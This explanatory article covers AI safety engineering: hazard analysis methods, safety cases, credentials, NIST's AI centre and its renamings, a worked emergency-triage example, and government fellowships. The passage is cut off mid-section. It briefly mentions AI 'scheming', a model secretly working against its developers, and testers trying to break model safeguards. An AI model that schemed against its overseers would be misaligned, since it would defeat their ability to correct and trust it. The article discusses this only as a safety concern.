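# Training and Credentials for AI Safety Engineers: NIST Fellowships, Certification and the Case for a Profession

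## Safety engineering, professional credentials and NIST

Safety engineering is the branch of engineering that identifies how a system could cause harm and designs, tests and documents the system to keep that risk acceptable. It developed around systems whose failures can kill people, such as aircraft, nuclear reactors, chemical plants and cars. Companies that build artificial intelligence now employ "AI safety engineers", and people disagree about what these engineers should know and whether anyone should check that they know it. The debate uses terms from the older safety fields and from the regulation of professions. In the United States, it also involves a standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

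### What safety engineers do

Safety engineers start work on a new airliner before the design is final. They list the ways the flight controls could hurt someone, estimate how bad each outcome would be and how often it might happen, and then change the design, for example by adding a second sensor or a backup computer, or by limiting what the software may command. The same work produces emergency shutdown and cooling systems in nuclear plants and shapes the brakes and stability control in cars. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) treats this exhaustive search for possible harms as central to the discipline. Methods for the search include failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which tabulates the ways each part can fail, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which also covers unsafe commands and missing feedback.

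Written standards set out much of this practice. IEC 61508 sets basic requirements for electronic safety systems in many industries, ISO 26262 adapts them to road vehicles, and DO-178C covers aviation software. Engineers often grade a system by its safety integrity level, from 1 to 4. The National Academies committee gives traffic lights as an example of level 1 and computerised aircraft flight controls as an example of level 4. Level 4 systems need more redundancy, more rigorous testing and tighter limits on operation. ISO 21448, a newer car standard, covers accidents in which nothing breaks, but the system meets a situation beyond its abilities or a driver misuses it in a foreseeable way. This standard matters a good deal for AI because a model can make a disastrous mistake even when every component is working.

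In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights. The National Academies committee calculates that, at that rate, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before being in a fatal accident.

Training a machine-learning model is a different kind of work. Most commonly, a developer gives the model many labelled examples, adjusts it until its predictions match the labels, and then scores it on examples held back from training. The score is usually an average, in which confusing two breeds of dog counts as much as failing to see a pedestrian. If a car's vision system detected 99.9 per cent of pedestrians, and most of those it missed were people pushing bicycles across unlit roads, a developer who wanted a higher average would have little reason to focus on them. A safety engineer would start with those misses and ask what the car does after one,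 whether radar would have caught it, and whether the car should drive on unlit roads at all. Safety engineers also work with much lower error rates. A system that made one fatal error in every thousand flights would be right 99.9 per cent of the time and about nine thousand times as dangerous as commercial jets were in 2022.

Safety engineers also need to know where a system will operate, because their evidence holds for conditions like those they considered during design. The list of conditions is fairly short for a lift or a braking system but not for a chatbot that answers anyone about anything, which is one reason the older methods can't be applied to chatbots unchanged.

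### Hazard, risk and safety case

A lift in a block of flats illustrates the main terms. A hazard is a state of a system that leads to harm when combined with unfavourable conditions. A landing door that stands open with no lift car behind it is a hazard. If a resident looking at a phone walks through it, for example, the fall is the harm. The National Academies committee defines harm to include injury, damage to health, and damage to property or the environment.

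Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the door lock of a lift fails once in ten years, and that one time in fifty somebody steps through and falls before it is repaired. The building would have one fall in 500 years, which its owner might consider negligible, but a city with 5,000 such lifts would have ten falls a year. Adding a second lock that fails one time in a hundred would reduce that to one fall a decade, provided that the two locks fail independently. If both use the same power supply, they may fail together, and then the second lock adds very little protection. Safety engineers spend a lot of their time on such dependencies.

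Engineers cannot decide alone whether one fall in a decade is good enough. The National Academies committee uses the term "tolerable risk" for the level that society accepts in a given context, and counts a system as safe when its risk is below that level. For example, passengers on a commercial flight expect a lower risk than a military crew in the same aircraft, and the Wright brothers accepted far more risk than anyone would today. Setting the level too high gets people hurt, while setting it too low blocks useful inventions. The committee wants engineers, companies, regulators and the public to set the level together, which is hard for aircraft and harder for AI, whose worst outcomes are still disputed.

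A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the lift, the claim might be that residents face no more than a tolerable risk of falling down the shaft. The argument is that no landing door can open unless the car is level with it. The evidence consists of the lock's design drawings, test results and maintenance records. The safety case applies only to the stated use, so one written for residents riding the lift does not cover a removal firm that wedges the door open with furniture.

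### Four kinds of credential

People often confuse licences, certifications, certificates of completion and accreditations. An American hospital has all four, and they are easiest to tell apart by who can take each one away and what the holder then loses.

A licence is legal permission to practise, and working without one is an offence. State medical boards, for example, license doctors. If a board revokes a doctor's licence, the doctor must stop treating patients in that state, even if the hospital or the patients want the doctor to continue.

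Certification is a voluntary credential from an independent body showing that a person has met a set standard. It usually requires an examination and renewal. The American Board of Internal Medicine, a private organisation, certifies specialists in that field. If it withdraws a doctor's certification, the doctor may still lawfully practise, but the loss can hurt because many hospitals and insurers want certified specialists. If enough employers insist on a voluntary credential, it can become close to compulsory without any change in the law.

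A certificate of completion proves that someone took a course. For example, a nurse may receive one after a half-day class on a new infusion pump. It is not based on an independent assessment of the nurse's competence, and it normally can't be revoked, because it only records that the nurse attended. The word "certified" on a CV is therefore ambiguous, since it may refer to a demanding examination with periodic renewal or to an afternoon of training videos.

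Accreditation is formal recognition that an organisation is competent to test, audit, certify or teach, or, in a hospital's case, to care for patients. The Joint Commission, a non-profit body, accredits many American hospitals and can withdraw its recognition. The hospital then loses a convenient way of showing that it qualifies for payment from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, but its doctors keep their licences. Conversely, a university with an accredited engineering degree can still graduate some weak engineers.

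### NIST and the AI Risk Management Framework

NIST is the US Department of Commerce's agency for measurement and voluntary technical standards. It calibrates instruments, sells reference materials that laboratories use to check their equipment, and provides official time. Its AI work follows the same pattern of research, testing, guidelines and help with standards, according to NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page last revised in September 2026. NIST staff also sit on the committees where industry and governments negotiate technical standards. In March 2026, NIST (2026) reported on a pilot project to speed up this process with "zero drafts", early texts that standards bodies can take over and develop. The first two cover the testing of AI systems and the documentation of datasets and models. Following such standards is voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires it.

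NIST does not license people in AI or any other field. Its closest equivalent is a programme that accredits laboratories rather than individuals. A credential with NIST's name in its description usually comes from another body that has built a course or examination around a NIST document.

The document in question is often the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which NIST released in January 2023 as a voluntary resource for organisations managing the risks of AI systems. It has four functions. "Govern" covers policies, responsibilities and culture; "map" covers the system's purpose, its setting and the people it may affect; "measure" covers tests and other risk assessments; and "manage" covers how the organisation responds to the risks, including the option of not deploying the system. The framework also lists the qualities of a trustworthy system, including safety, security, reliability,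 privacy and fairness. It sets no pass mark, and organisations decide how much risk to tolerate and which parts of the framework to use, so two companies can both follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same product. Its text may also change for political reasons. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a revision that removes references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, and in March 2026 NIST still listed a revised framework among its future work.

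### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

NIST's unit for testing advanced AI has had three names in three years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the government announced at an international summit in Britain on 1 November 2023, following President Biden's executive order on AI. NIST (2023) said the institute would improve organisations' ability to evaluate AI systems and support the use of the AI RMF. A consortium of outside companies and research groups would help develop the tests.

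In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Secretary of Commerce, announced plans to turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety" from its name. NIST (2025) slides from that month describe the centre as industry's main government contact for testing and joint research. Its new tasks from the Department of Commerce included looking for back doors in foreign adversaries' AI systems and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

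The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The name follows from the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September in which President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their non-statutory documents. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, last updated on 30 September, already uses the new name, and a month later FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described the centre as "recently renamed".

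Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect far beyond that of humans, but the federal term means something much more ordinary. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order adopts the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards human-defined objectives. A program that scores loan applications therefore counts as Super Intelligence in a NIST document. In early December 2026, Giella still found both terms in use on departmental websites.

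The latest renaming barely changed the centre's mandate. The tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match the Commerce Department's earlier list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Staff write guidelines, help industry develop voluntary standards, and test American and foreign models for abilities relevant to national security, mainly in cyberattack, biology and chemical weapons. Companies choose whether to take part. NIST says that under some agreements, developers give the centre's staff privileged access to models before and after release, and waive their terms of service so that testers can try to break the safeguards.

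One example of the work is a chemistry test from October 2026, which Scale AI built in partnership with the centre. The centre chose the subject. The test has 600 questions with both harmless and harmful uses, and Scale ran about 30 leading models on it. The models answered roughly half of the questions accurately, and the best reached about 67 per cent. The researchers expected models to refuse more often where the danger was high and the benefit low. Scale's research lead told FedScoop that the models showed no such pattern and mostly answered even when they had recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose.

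The centre's independence is now disputed. It formally reports to the director of NIST, but in November 2026 the Associated Press reported that its officials "recently were asked to informally report" to a White House office as well (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). The same story, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the division is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. However, NIST is inviting comments until 22 February 2027 on a CAISSI draft about measuring how much AI helps its users. Perhaps the centre has stopped publishing test results but not guidance, or perhaps the draft came out after the story. A professional credential based on the centre's work would depend on a small office whose name and priorities have changed with politics.

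### A job title without entry requirements

NIST tests systems and advises organisations, but it does not control who may call themselves an AI safety engineer. Some jurisdictions restrict the word "engineer", but otherwise anyone may use the title and any employer may confer it. People with the title may train a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, attack the model to see whether the refusals hold, or write the software that monitors it after release. They need not have studied the same things, and some have never encountered a hazard analysis. For jobs at CAISI, where the government's own testers work, the NIST careers page lists US citizenship as a requirement but mentions no licence or certification.

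Turning AI safety engineering into a profession with entry requirements would take at least an agreed body of knowledge on which members are examined, and an organisation with the power to turn people away. Some people want a licence, as in medicine. Others want a distinct discipline with its own degrees and methods but no legal barrier to entry. Opponents of licensing expect it to shut out capable people without making anything safer. Some would leave individuals alone and accredit the organisations that test AI systems, or approve the systems themselves. Much of the disagreement is about two matters of fact. The first is how many questions in AI safety have settled answers, which examiners need. The second is whether a credential would change what a company does, since it protects the public only if it does. For instance, the engineer who holds it may think a model is unsafe when the employer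 wants to release it.

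## What training in AI safety engineering teaches

An examination for AI safety engineers would have to cover methods that can be taught and tested. The older safety fields supply several, including STPA, FMEA and the safety case, and machine learning adds topics such as how to tell when a model's answer is uncertain. To see how these methods work, suppose a hospital wants an AI assistant that ranks patients by urgency as they arrive in the emergency department, so that a nurse can decide who should see a doctor first.

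Some hospitals already use such tools. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes one that an American health system introduced in three emergency departments between 2021 and 2023. The software uses a patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, medical problems and means of arrival to estimate the chances of critical care, emergency surgery and admission. It then recommends a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5, which the nurse may overrule. After its introduction, the share of visits at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9 to 35.4 per cent. Patients at those levels commonly go to a fast track, where staff can treat them quickly and without a bed. This shortens the queue, but more patients depend on a low ranking being correct. The hospital and figures in the worked example are invented.

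### Finding hazards with STPA

Some accidents happen even though every part works as designed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the legs touched the ground. The leg sensors also normally gave a false signal when the legs unfolded, but nobody had written this into the software requirements, so the software treated the signal as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. STPA is a four-step method for finding such problems early, preferably before the design is settled.

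The analyst first lists the losses, which are anything the people involved value and are not prepared to lose. At the hospital these might be a patient's life or health, the privacy of medical records and the staff's time. The analyst then lists the hazards that could lead to those losses, such as "a patient with a life-threatening condition waits more than ten minutes for a doctor". Leveson and Thomas advise against listing more than about seven to ten hazards. They also advise against describing a hazard as "unsafe", because the hazard is supposed to define what unsafe means. Listing "the model fails" as a hazard would also be a mistake, because it is only one possible cause of a long wait. The analyst then reverses each hazard to get a safety constraint. In this example, a patient with a life-threatening condition must reach a doctor within ten minutes, and if that doesn't happen, somebody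 must notice and act.

The next step is a diagram of who controls what. Hospital managers are at the top and set staffing, procedures and targets. Below them, the nurse decides where each patient goes. Information flows back up to the nurse, who sees the patient and the vital signs, and to managers, who receive waiting times and incident reports. The model's place in the diagram depends on the hospital's rules. If nurses may ignore its ranking, it only supplies information. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) analysed a Dutch warning system, still under development, for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) in premature babies. It concluded that such a model in effect becomes a controller once doctors have to use it. A manager could make the model a controller less openly by counting how often each nurse disagrees with it.

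Drawing the diagram is sometimes enough to expose a fault. At this hospital, nobody tells the nurse when a patient who was ranked as able to wait ends up in intensive care, so the nurse can't learn which rankings to distrust.

In the third step, the analyst works out how each control action could cause a hazard. Leveson and Thomas list four ways and maintain that there are no others.

| What goes wrong | Example at the hospital |
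|---|---|
| Nobody takes the action | The nurse does not send a patient with sepsis to a doctor |
| Somebody takes the action in the wrong situation | The nurse sends a patient with a sprained wrist to the only free doctor while a patient with chest pain waits |
| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The nurse sends a patient with a stroke to a doctor 40 minutes after arrival |
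| The action stops too soon or goes on too long | The nurse stops observing a patient with a head injury after 20 minutes instead of four hours |

Each entry has to state the situation, because the same action can be safe in one situation and unsafe in another. Sending someone with a sprained wrist to a doctor, for example, is harmless on a quiet night. The entry must describe the actual situation, even if the nurse is mistaken about it. Mistaken beliefs belong to the fourth step, in which the analyst works backwards from each unsafe action to scenarios that would explain it.

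In the sepsis scenario, nobody takes the patient's temperature because the thermometer is in use elsewhere, and the software fills the gap with a normal value. The model ranks the patient at level 4, and the nurse moves on, assuming that the ranking rests on a real reading. In another scenario, managers reward short assessment times, so the nurse doesn't repeat a doubtful measurement. In a third, the nurse correctly moves the patient up to level 1, but the doctors' screen refreshes only every 15 minutes. Rismani and colleagues add scenarios in which the model changes after release, which analysts of conventional systems don't usually consider. If the supplier retrains the model, it may start making mistakes about patients it used to rank well, and the nurses won't know.

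Engineers derive design constraints from the scenarios. The software must not rank a patient whose vital signs are incomplete. A new ranking must reach the doctors' screen within seconds, and a doctor must acknowledge it. The supplier must not install a retrained model until the hospital has tested it on its own patients. Engineers can trace each constraint back through a scenario and an unsafe action to a hazard and a loss, so anyone who later wants to drop a constraint can see what it was for.

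Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes that those methods did and many more, at a lower cost. But they developed STPA, and for evidence they mostly refer readers to presentations at MIT workshops on it. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports that in a Google pilot study on the reliability of an online service, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose detection at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

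STPA does not produce probabilities. Analysts deliberately consider the worst case, so a hospital with 200 scenarios can rank them by the losses they lead to but not by likelihood.

### Scoring failures with FMEA

Engineers who want to rank failures by likelihood as well as severity often use FMEA. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, traces the idea to a 1949 American military standard. Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s. A team lists how each part of a product or process could fail and what would follow. It then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency of occurrence and detection, where a 10 for detection means that existing checks would almost certainly miss the failure. The team multiplies the three scores to get a "risk priority number" and starts with the highest. Three rows for the hospital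 might look like this.

| Failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software fills in a normal value for a missing temperature | A patient with sepsis waits and may die | 10 | 3 | 4 | 120 |
| Model ranks sprained joints one level too high | Other patients wait a few minutes longer | 3 | 8 | 5 | 120 |
| Waiting-room screen shows waits that are ten minutes too short | Patients are annoyed | 2 | 9 | 7 | 126 |

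By this measure, the hospital should correct the waiting-room screen first, and the missing temperature is no more urgent than the sprained joints. In a simpler example from Barsalou, scores of 10, 6 and 2 multiply to 120, and so do scores of 2, 6 and 10, although one failure threatens someone's life and customers would hardly notice the other.

The problem is multiplying the scores. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) explains that the scores only rank failures. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but there is no reason to think it is twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. The 1,000 possible combinations of scores yield only 120 different products. Small disagreements about a score can also change the product a lot. A failure with a severity of 3 and other scores of 8 and 8 has a product of 192, as does one with a severity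 of 8 and other scores of 3 and 8. Raising the severity by one point adds 64 to the first product and 24 to the second.

In 2019 the American and German car industry associations published an alternative to multiplying the three scores, called Action Priority. Engineers look up the scores in a table that gives most weight to severity and least to detection, and read off a high, medium or low priority. In Barsalou's example, the life-threatening failure gets a high priority and the other a low one. Many hospitals still multiply the scores, as in *Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital redesign of the intraoperative frozen-section specimen*. They also disagree on what counts as a high product. *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods in Pediatric and Adolescent* lists projects with thresholds of 65, 150 and 212.5, though some of this variation comes from different scoring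 scales.

The list of failures can be as doubtful as the scores. Shebl and colleagues recruited teams at two English hospitals to analyse how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, then compared the results with three years of incident reports. Seven of the 22 relevant incidents involved doses that patients never received, a failure neither team had listed. Twenty-two incidents is a small sample, and staff don't report everything that goes wrong, but a missed dose is an ordinary failure that the teams would have found by reading the incident reports first.

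FMEA teams also consider one failure at a time and leave out harm caused by several events together, which Barsalou counts as a weakness. This matters for the assistant because an urgent patient at this hospital goes unnoticed only if the model and the nurse both miss that patient.

### The nurse as a safeguard

Suppose 10,000 urgent patients arrive in a year and the model misses 2 per cent of them, or 200. A nurse who judges every patient independently catches 90 per cent of those misses, which leaves 20, while a nurse who has come to defer to the model catches only half, which leaves 100. Five times as many urgent patients go unnoticed when the nurse defers, even though the model is equally accurate.

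These figures are invented but plausible. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reports that AI tools ranked the patient too low in 2 to 17.2 per cent of assessments, although the studies it covers used different definitions. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment on deference by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers. The AI was simulated and wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the percentages may not apply to an emergency department.

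A nurse can also miss the same patients as the model without trusting it at all. *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation* warns that algorithms trained mostly on typical male heart patients can miss women whose symptoms are fatigue, nausea and jaw pain. A nurse who learned from the same typical cases may overlook them too. Suppose 120 of the model's 200 misses are women with these symptoms, and the nurse catches 40 per cent of them and 95 per cent of the other 80. Then 76 urgent patients (72 plus 4) go unnoticed. A hospital that had measured the nurse's skill on typical patients would have expected far fewer.

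A second safeguard adds little if it fails together with the first, so the two must be designed to fail independently. The hospital could require the nurse to enter a triage level before the screen shows the model's. It could also send anyone with very low blood pressure straight to a doctor, whatever level the nurse and the model assign. These measures take time, and managers will be tempted to drop them because shorter stays are one of the main benefits that Levin and colleagues measured.

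### A safety case for the assistant

A safety case brings this work together in a form that outsiders can challenge. The hospital might begin by claiming that the nurse and the assistant together miss no more than 3 in every 1,000 urgent adult patients in its emergency department.

The argument divides the claim into four smaller ones. The model misses about 2 per cent of urgent patients. The nurse, who ranks each patient before seeing the model's answer, catches about 90 per cent of those misses. Children and patients with incomplete vital signs bypass the model. If any of this stops being true, the hospital will find out within a month.

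Each part needs its own evidence. The hospital has measured the miss rate by testing the model on the records of 10,000 past urgent patients. To test the nurse's role, it has run a trial in which nurses assessed the 200 patients the model missed. Software tests show that the bypass works, and a monitoring plan names the person who must read the monthly figures.

A good reviewer would start with the sample sizes. With 10,000 records, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 2.3 per cent. The nurses' trial had only 200 patients, so their true catch rate could be as low as 86 per cent. If both rates were that bad, the two together would miss about 3.2 urgent patients in 1,000, which is more than the claim allows. The reviewer might add that nurses in a trial know they are being watched. The hospital can then test more patients, weaken the claim or add a safeguard. Without the written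 argument, people might not have noticed how heavily the case depended on a small trial.

Safety cases for general-purpose AI would have to cover much stranger dangers, such as "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its developers. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* cites Greenblatt's view that AI companies are unlikely to produce highly convincing safety cases, because they would have to secure their models very well and deal with scheming.

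### Integrity levels and failure rates

Safety integrity levels set numerical limits on how often a function may fail. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) gives approximate limits from IEC 61508. For a function in continuous use, level 1 allows about one failure in 100,000 hours and level 4 about one in 100 million hours. For a function that people rarely need, the limits are one failure in ten uses at level 1 and one in 10,000 at level 4.

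An engineer who rated the hospital's assistant on the scale for rare use would make it look much safer than it is. That scale measures failures per use, so a model that misses 2 per cent of urgent patients would reach level 1, and the model with an independent nurse, at 0.2 per cent, would reach level 2. But the assistant works around the clock, so the hourly scale applies. Level 1 on that scale allows one failure in about 11 years, and the model and nurse together would miss an urgent patient about every 18 days.

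Car engineers choose a safety level by judging how severe the injuries could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. Only the worst combination gets the top level, D. For example, an airbag going off by mistake is level D, and both rear lights failing is level A. The level applies to the whole function, so engineers can sometimes build a level D function from two level B components if the components are independent. As cars drive themselves more, drivers will be less able to correct failures, so some functions will need a higher level.

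Failure rates are hard to state for any software. Metal parts wear out partly at random, so engineers can estimate how many will break in a year, but a software fault produces the same error whenever the same conditions occur. Lohn quotes the aviation standard DO-178C, under which the likelihood of a software error "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures". In *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*, testers entered descriptions of patients into a symptom checker 390 times, and it gave the right urgency in 91 per cent of trials. All 25 rankings that were too low came from four descriptions. Two of these concerned children who were very thirsty or urinating a lot, and the checker ranked them too low every time. Its failure rate in practice would depend on how many such children used it.

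Testing alone can't establish very low failure rates. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a function fails less than once in 100 million hours, engineers would need about 300 million hours of operation without a failure, or roughly 34,000 years. For conventional software, they rely heavily on reviewing the code, because designers have decided in advance how the system will respond, but a learned model has no comparable set of decisions to review.

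Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, argue that AI systems break most of the assumptions behind traditional safety engineering. Engineers assumed that a human could take over, that the system's behaviour was predictable enough to test, that its operating context was well defined and that its specification was complete before use. The hospital still has a human who can take over, but it has no complete specification because nobody can write down what every urgent patient looks like. That is a large part of why it wanted a learned model.

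### What machine learning adds

A learned model's training data largely take the place of a specification, as the National Academies committee points out, so the data need their own requirements. The hospital's requirements would cover patients' ages and conditions, a minimum number of cases of each rare emergency, the measuring instruments, and how staff decide the correct answer.

Correct answers are hard to get. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* cites American data in which 32.2 per cent of visits had the wrong urgency level. Most of these levels were too high, but in 3.3 per cent of all visits the level was too low. A model trained on nurses' levels will learn their mistakes. The tool that Levin and colleagues studied instead predicts what later happened to the patient. But a patient treated in time may never need critical care,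 so an urgent case can look mild in the record. Testing can also miss instrument errors. Pulse oximeters, for example, overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin, and the same error is likely to be in both the training and test data.

The intended operating domain, meaning the conditions that the evidence covers, might be adults at this hospital with complete vital signs. "Emergency departments" would be too broad. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* cites research in Lebanon which found that AI ranking systems needed extensive adaptation to local diseases, language and ways of describing illness. Conditions also change within one hospital, for instance when influenza arrives or a nearby clinic closes. Standard learning methods assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, and the National Academies committee warns that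 these methods break down when the source changes. Software can flag unusual patients, but Lohn notes that little can be learned from a flag about how the model will perform on them. Flags are most useful when there is something safe to fall back on, such as a nurse who still ranks patients unaided often enough to be good at it.

Trainees also learn to check whether a model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 20 per cent chance of needing intensive care, about 20 should need it. Conformal prediction is one way to use uncertainty. It gives a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, instead of a single answer. The National Academies committee illustrates it with photographs of a fox squirrel and sets of labels designed to include the right one 99 per cent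 of the time.

To build such sets for the hospital, an engineer takes 999 past patients who were not in the training data and notes the probability the model gave to each patient's correct level. The engineer sorts these probabilities from highest to lowest and finds the 990th. If it is 7 per cent, the software lists, for each new patient, every level to which the model gives at least 7 per cent. Suppose the model gives a patient 1 per cent for level 1, 10 for level 2, 70 for level 3, 17 for level 4 and 2 for level 5. The set then contains levels 2, 3 and 4. The model's best guess is level 3, but because the set includes level 2, the nurse should treat the patient as level 2 until someone rules that out.

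The 99 per cent is an average over patients like the 999, so the sets may be right less often for some groups. If they were right only 90 per cent of the time for a twentieth of patients, and about 99.5 per cent of the time for everyone else, the average would still be 99 per cent. The average may also drop when influenza arrives. A set counts as right if it agrees with the recorded level, which may itself be wrong.

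Overall accuracy hides the same kinds of problem, so safety engineers compare test results by age, sex, skin colour, language and condition. They count a missed heart attack as worse than a missed fracture. They also make small changes to the inputs, since a temperature a tenth of a degree higher should not move a patient by two levels. The National Academies committee wants public test datasets that divide a task into scenarios and include how severe the harm could be in each, but few exist. The engineers should also test the nurse and the model together, because the safety case covers the pair.

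After release, the hospital has to keep monitoring how the model is used. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and examining cases where a correct first decision became a wrong one. If nurses used to overrule the model for 12 patients in 100 and now do so for 2, the model may have improved or the nurses may have stopped checking, and these records help reviewers tell which. When an urgent patient goes unnoticed, the reviewers return to the control diagram, find the scenario and look for other patients it could have affected. They can't rely on incident reports alone, because some patients sent home too early will go elsewhere or die, and the hospital may never hear of it. The hospital could also check a random sample of low-ranked patients a few days later.

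### Courses and teaching materials

Leveson and Thomas wrote their handbook partly for classes on STPA, and its contents could serve as a syllabus. It has a long chapter on the method's four steps, followed by chapters on system engineering, workplace safety, analysing organisations, early signs of rising risk, safety management and introducing STPA in a large company. The appendices contain more examples and an introduction to engineering for people from other fields. No chapter or appendix is about training data or the statistics of learned models. Someone who has mastered the book would probably find the problem with the missing temperature, but might not know how to test whether the model works as well for women as for men.

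Thomas (2024), who co-wrote the handbook, tells tutorial attendees in *STPA Scenarios New Approach* that reading the handbook is not enough to become proficient and that they also need training and practice with a qualified instructor. The fourth step seems to cause the most difficulty. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) teaches a more formal way of writing scenarios, partly because beginners get stuck and partly so that reviewers can find gaps.

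Rismani and colleagues adapted the course to AI in a guideline called PHASE, which keeps the four steps. In the first, analysts also consider losses such as privacy and creativity, and examine how developers collect data and build the model as well as how people use it. In the second, they account for the model's role, which may be adviser in one setting and controller in another. In the fourth, they look for harm from models that change after release. These additions help people decide what to look for, but an engineer still needs statistics to find out how often the model misses a patient.

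The National Academies committee's research agenda is the closest thing to a syllabus for the statistical half. Its headings include data requirements, test datasets, learning under changing conditions, models that rely on coincidences in the data, uncertainty, and verification and testing. A lecturer could build a term's course on them, but much of the material would be open problems. For example, conformal prediction works for predicting one of five urgency levels, but the committee knows of no general method for more complex predictions, such as the paths of all the cars and cyclists around a vehicle. Methods for proving that a neural network behaves correctly work on small networks but cannot yet give meaningful guarantees for large language models. The agenda is meant for researchers, so it has no exercises or worked cases. The committee thinks that combining it with safety engineering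 will require a new discipline.

An examiner could already mark much of this material. A hazard description that uses the word "unsafe" is wrong, and so is a calculation that counts a nurse who tends to defer as an independent check. Scenarios are harder to mark because the best ones come from people who know the workplace. A candidate who has spent a night in an emergency department is more likely to think of a missing thermometer than one who has only read the handbook.

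## Fellowships linked to NIST and how they compare with others

NIST does not appear to have ever run a fellowship under the name "AI safety engineering". The CAISSI careers page, last updated on 30 September 2026, does not list one. The closest in name was the 2024 AI Safety Fellowship run by TechCongress, a non-profit that places technologists in government. Technical people do spend a year or more at NIST working on AI, but they arrive by several routes, and some never become government employees.

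| Route | Who selects | Who employs or pays | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fellowship (2024 only) | A selection board independent of the agencies | TechCongress offered a stipend | 12 months |
| Professional Research Experience Program (PREP) | A NIST researcher, with recommendations from universities | A partner university, using NIST's money | Often a year |
| NRC Research Associateship | A national competition | NIST | Up to two years |
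| Guest researcher | NIST, by agreement | Not employed by NIST | Varies |
| Direct hire | NIST | NIST | Extendable up to four years |

### TechCongress's AI Safety Fellowship

TechCongress normally places people in Congress. In 2024 it announced a 12-month programme for the executive branch, where President Biden's executive order on AI had given agencies a long list of new tasks. It offered fellows $190,000 a year, called the programme a "stopgap" and said it would not run it again. It hoped that agencies would see what the fellows could do and then hire their own experts. This had worked once before. In 2020 TechCongress started a fellowship to help Congress move its operations online, and the House of Representatives later created and funded a permanent digital service.

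TechCongress looked for at least seven years of work or postgraduate study in AI, computer science or another relevant field, but said that successful candidates might not meet every requirement. Fellows would research risk management, auditing and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), prepare threat assessments and advise agency leaders. They would contribute to model testing by informing the automated evaluations that other engineers were building. The job was therefore closer to advising engineers and explaining their work to officials than to engineering.

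The selection board read applications with the names removed. Although the programme was for technologists, only one of TechCongress's six criteria covered technical ability, and it also covered professional achievements. The others included leadership potential, communication skills and how the applicant planned to use the fellowship in their career. Fellows also had to sign a statement that they had no conflict of interest, which covered their own and their partners' financial interests.

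It is unclear whether any of the fellows worked at NIST. TechCongress named the departments of Commerce, State, Energy and Homeland Security as possible hosts and settled each placement when it made the offer. NIST's AI Safety Institute was a plausible host because NIST is part of the Department of Commerce and TechCongress expected fellows to work in Washington or San Francisco, the two cities where the institute's successor, CAISI, now has offices.

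TechCongress also has a web page for an "AI Security Fellowship", which is probably its AI Safety Fellowship under a new name. The page gives the same starting dates in August and September 2024, describes the same duties almost word for word, and still uses the name "AI Safety Fellowship" in its conflict-of-interest rules.

The fellows' main assignment ended partway through their year. TechCongress had built the duties around Biden's executive order, which President Trump rescinded soon after taking office in January 2025. Fellows who started on schedule would have been four or five months into the job.

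### University posts at NIST

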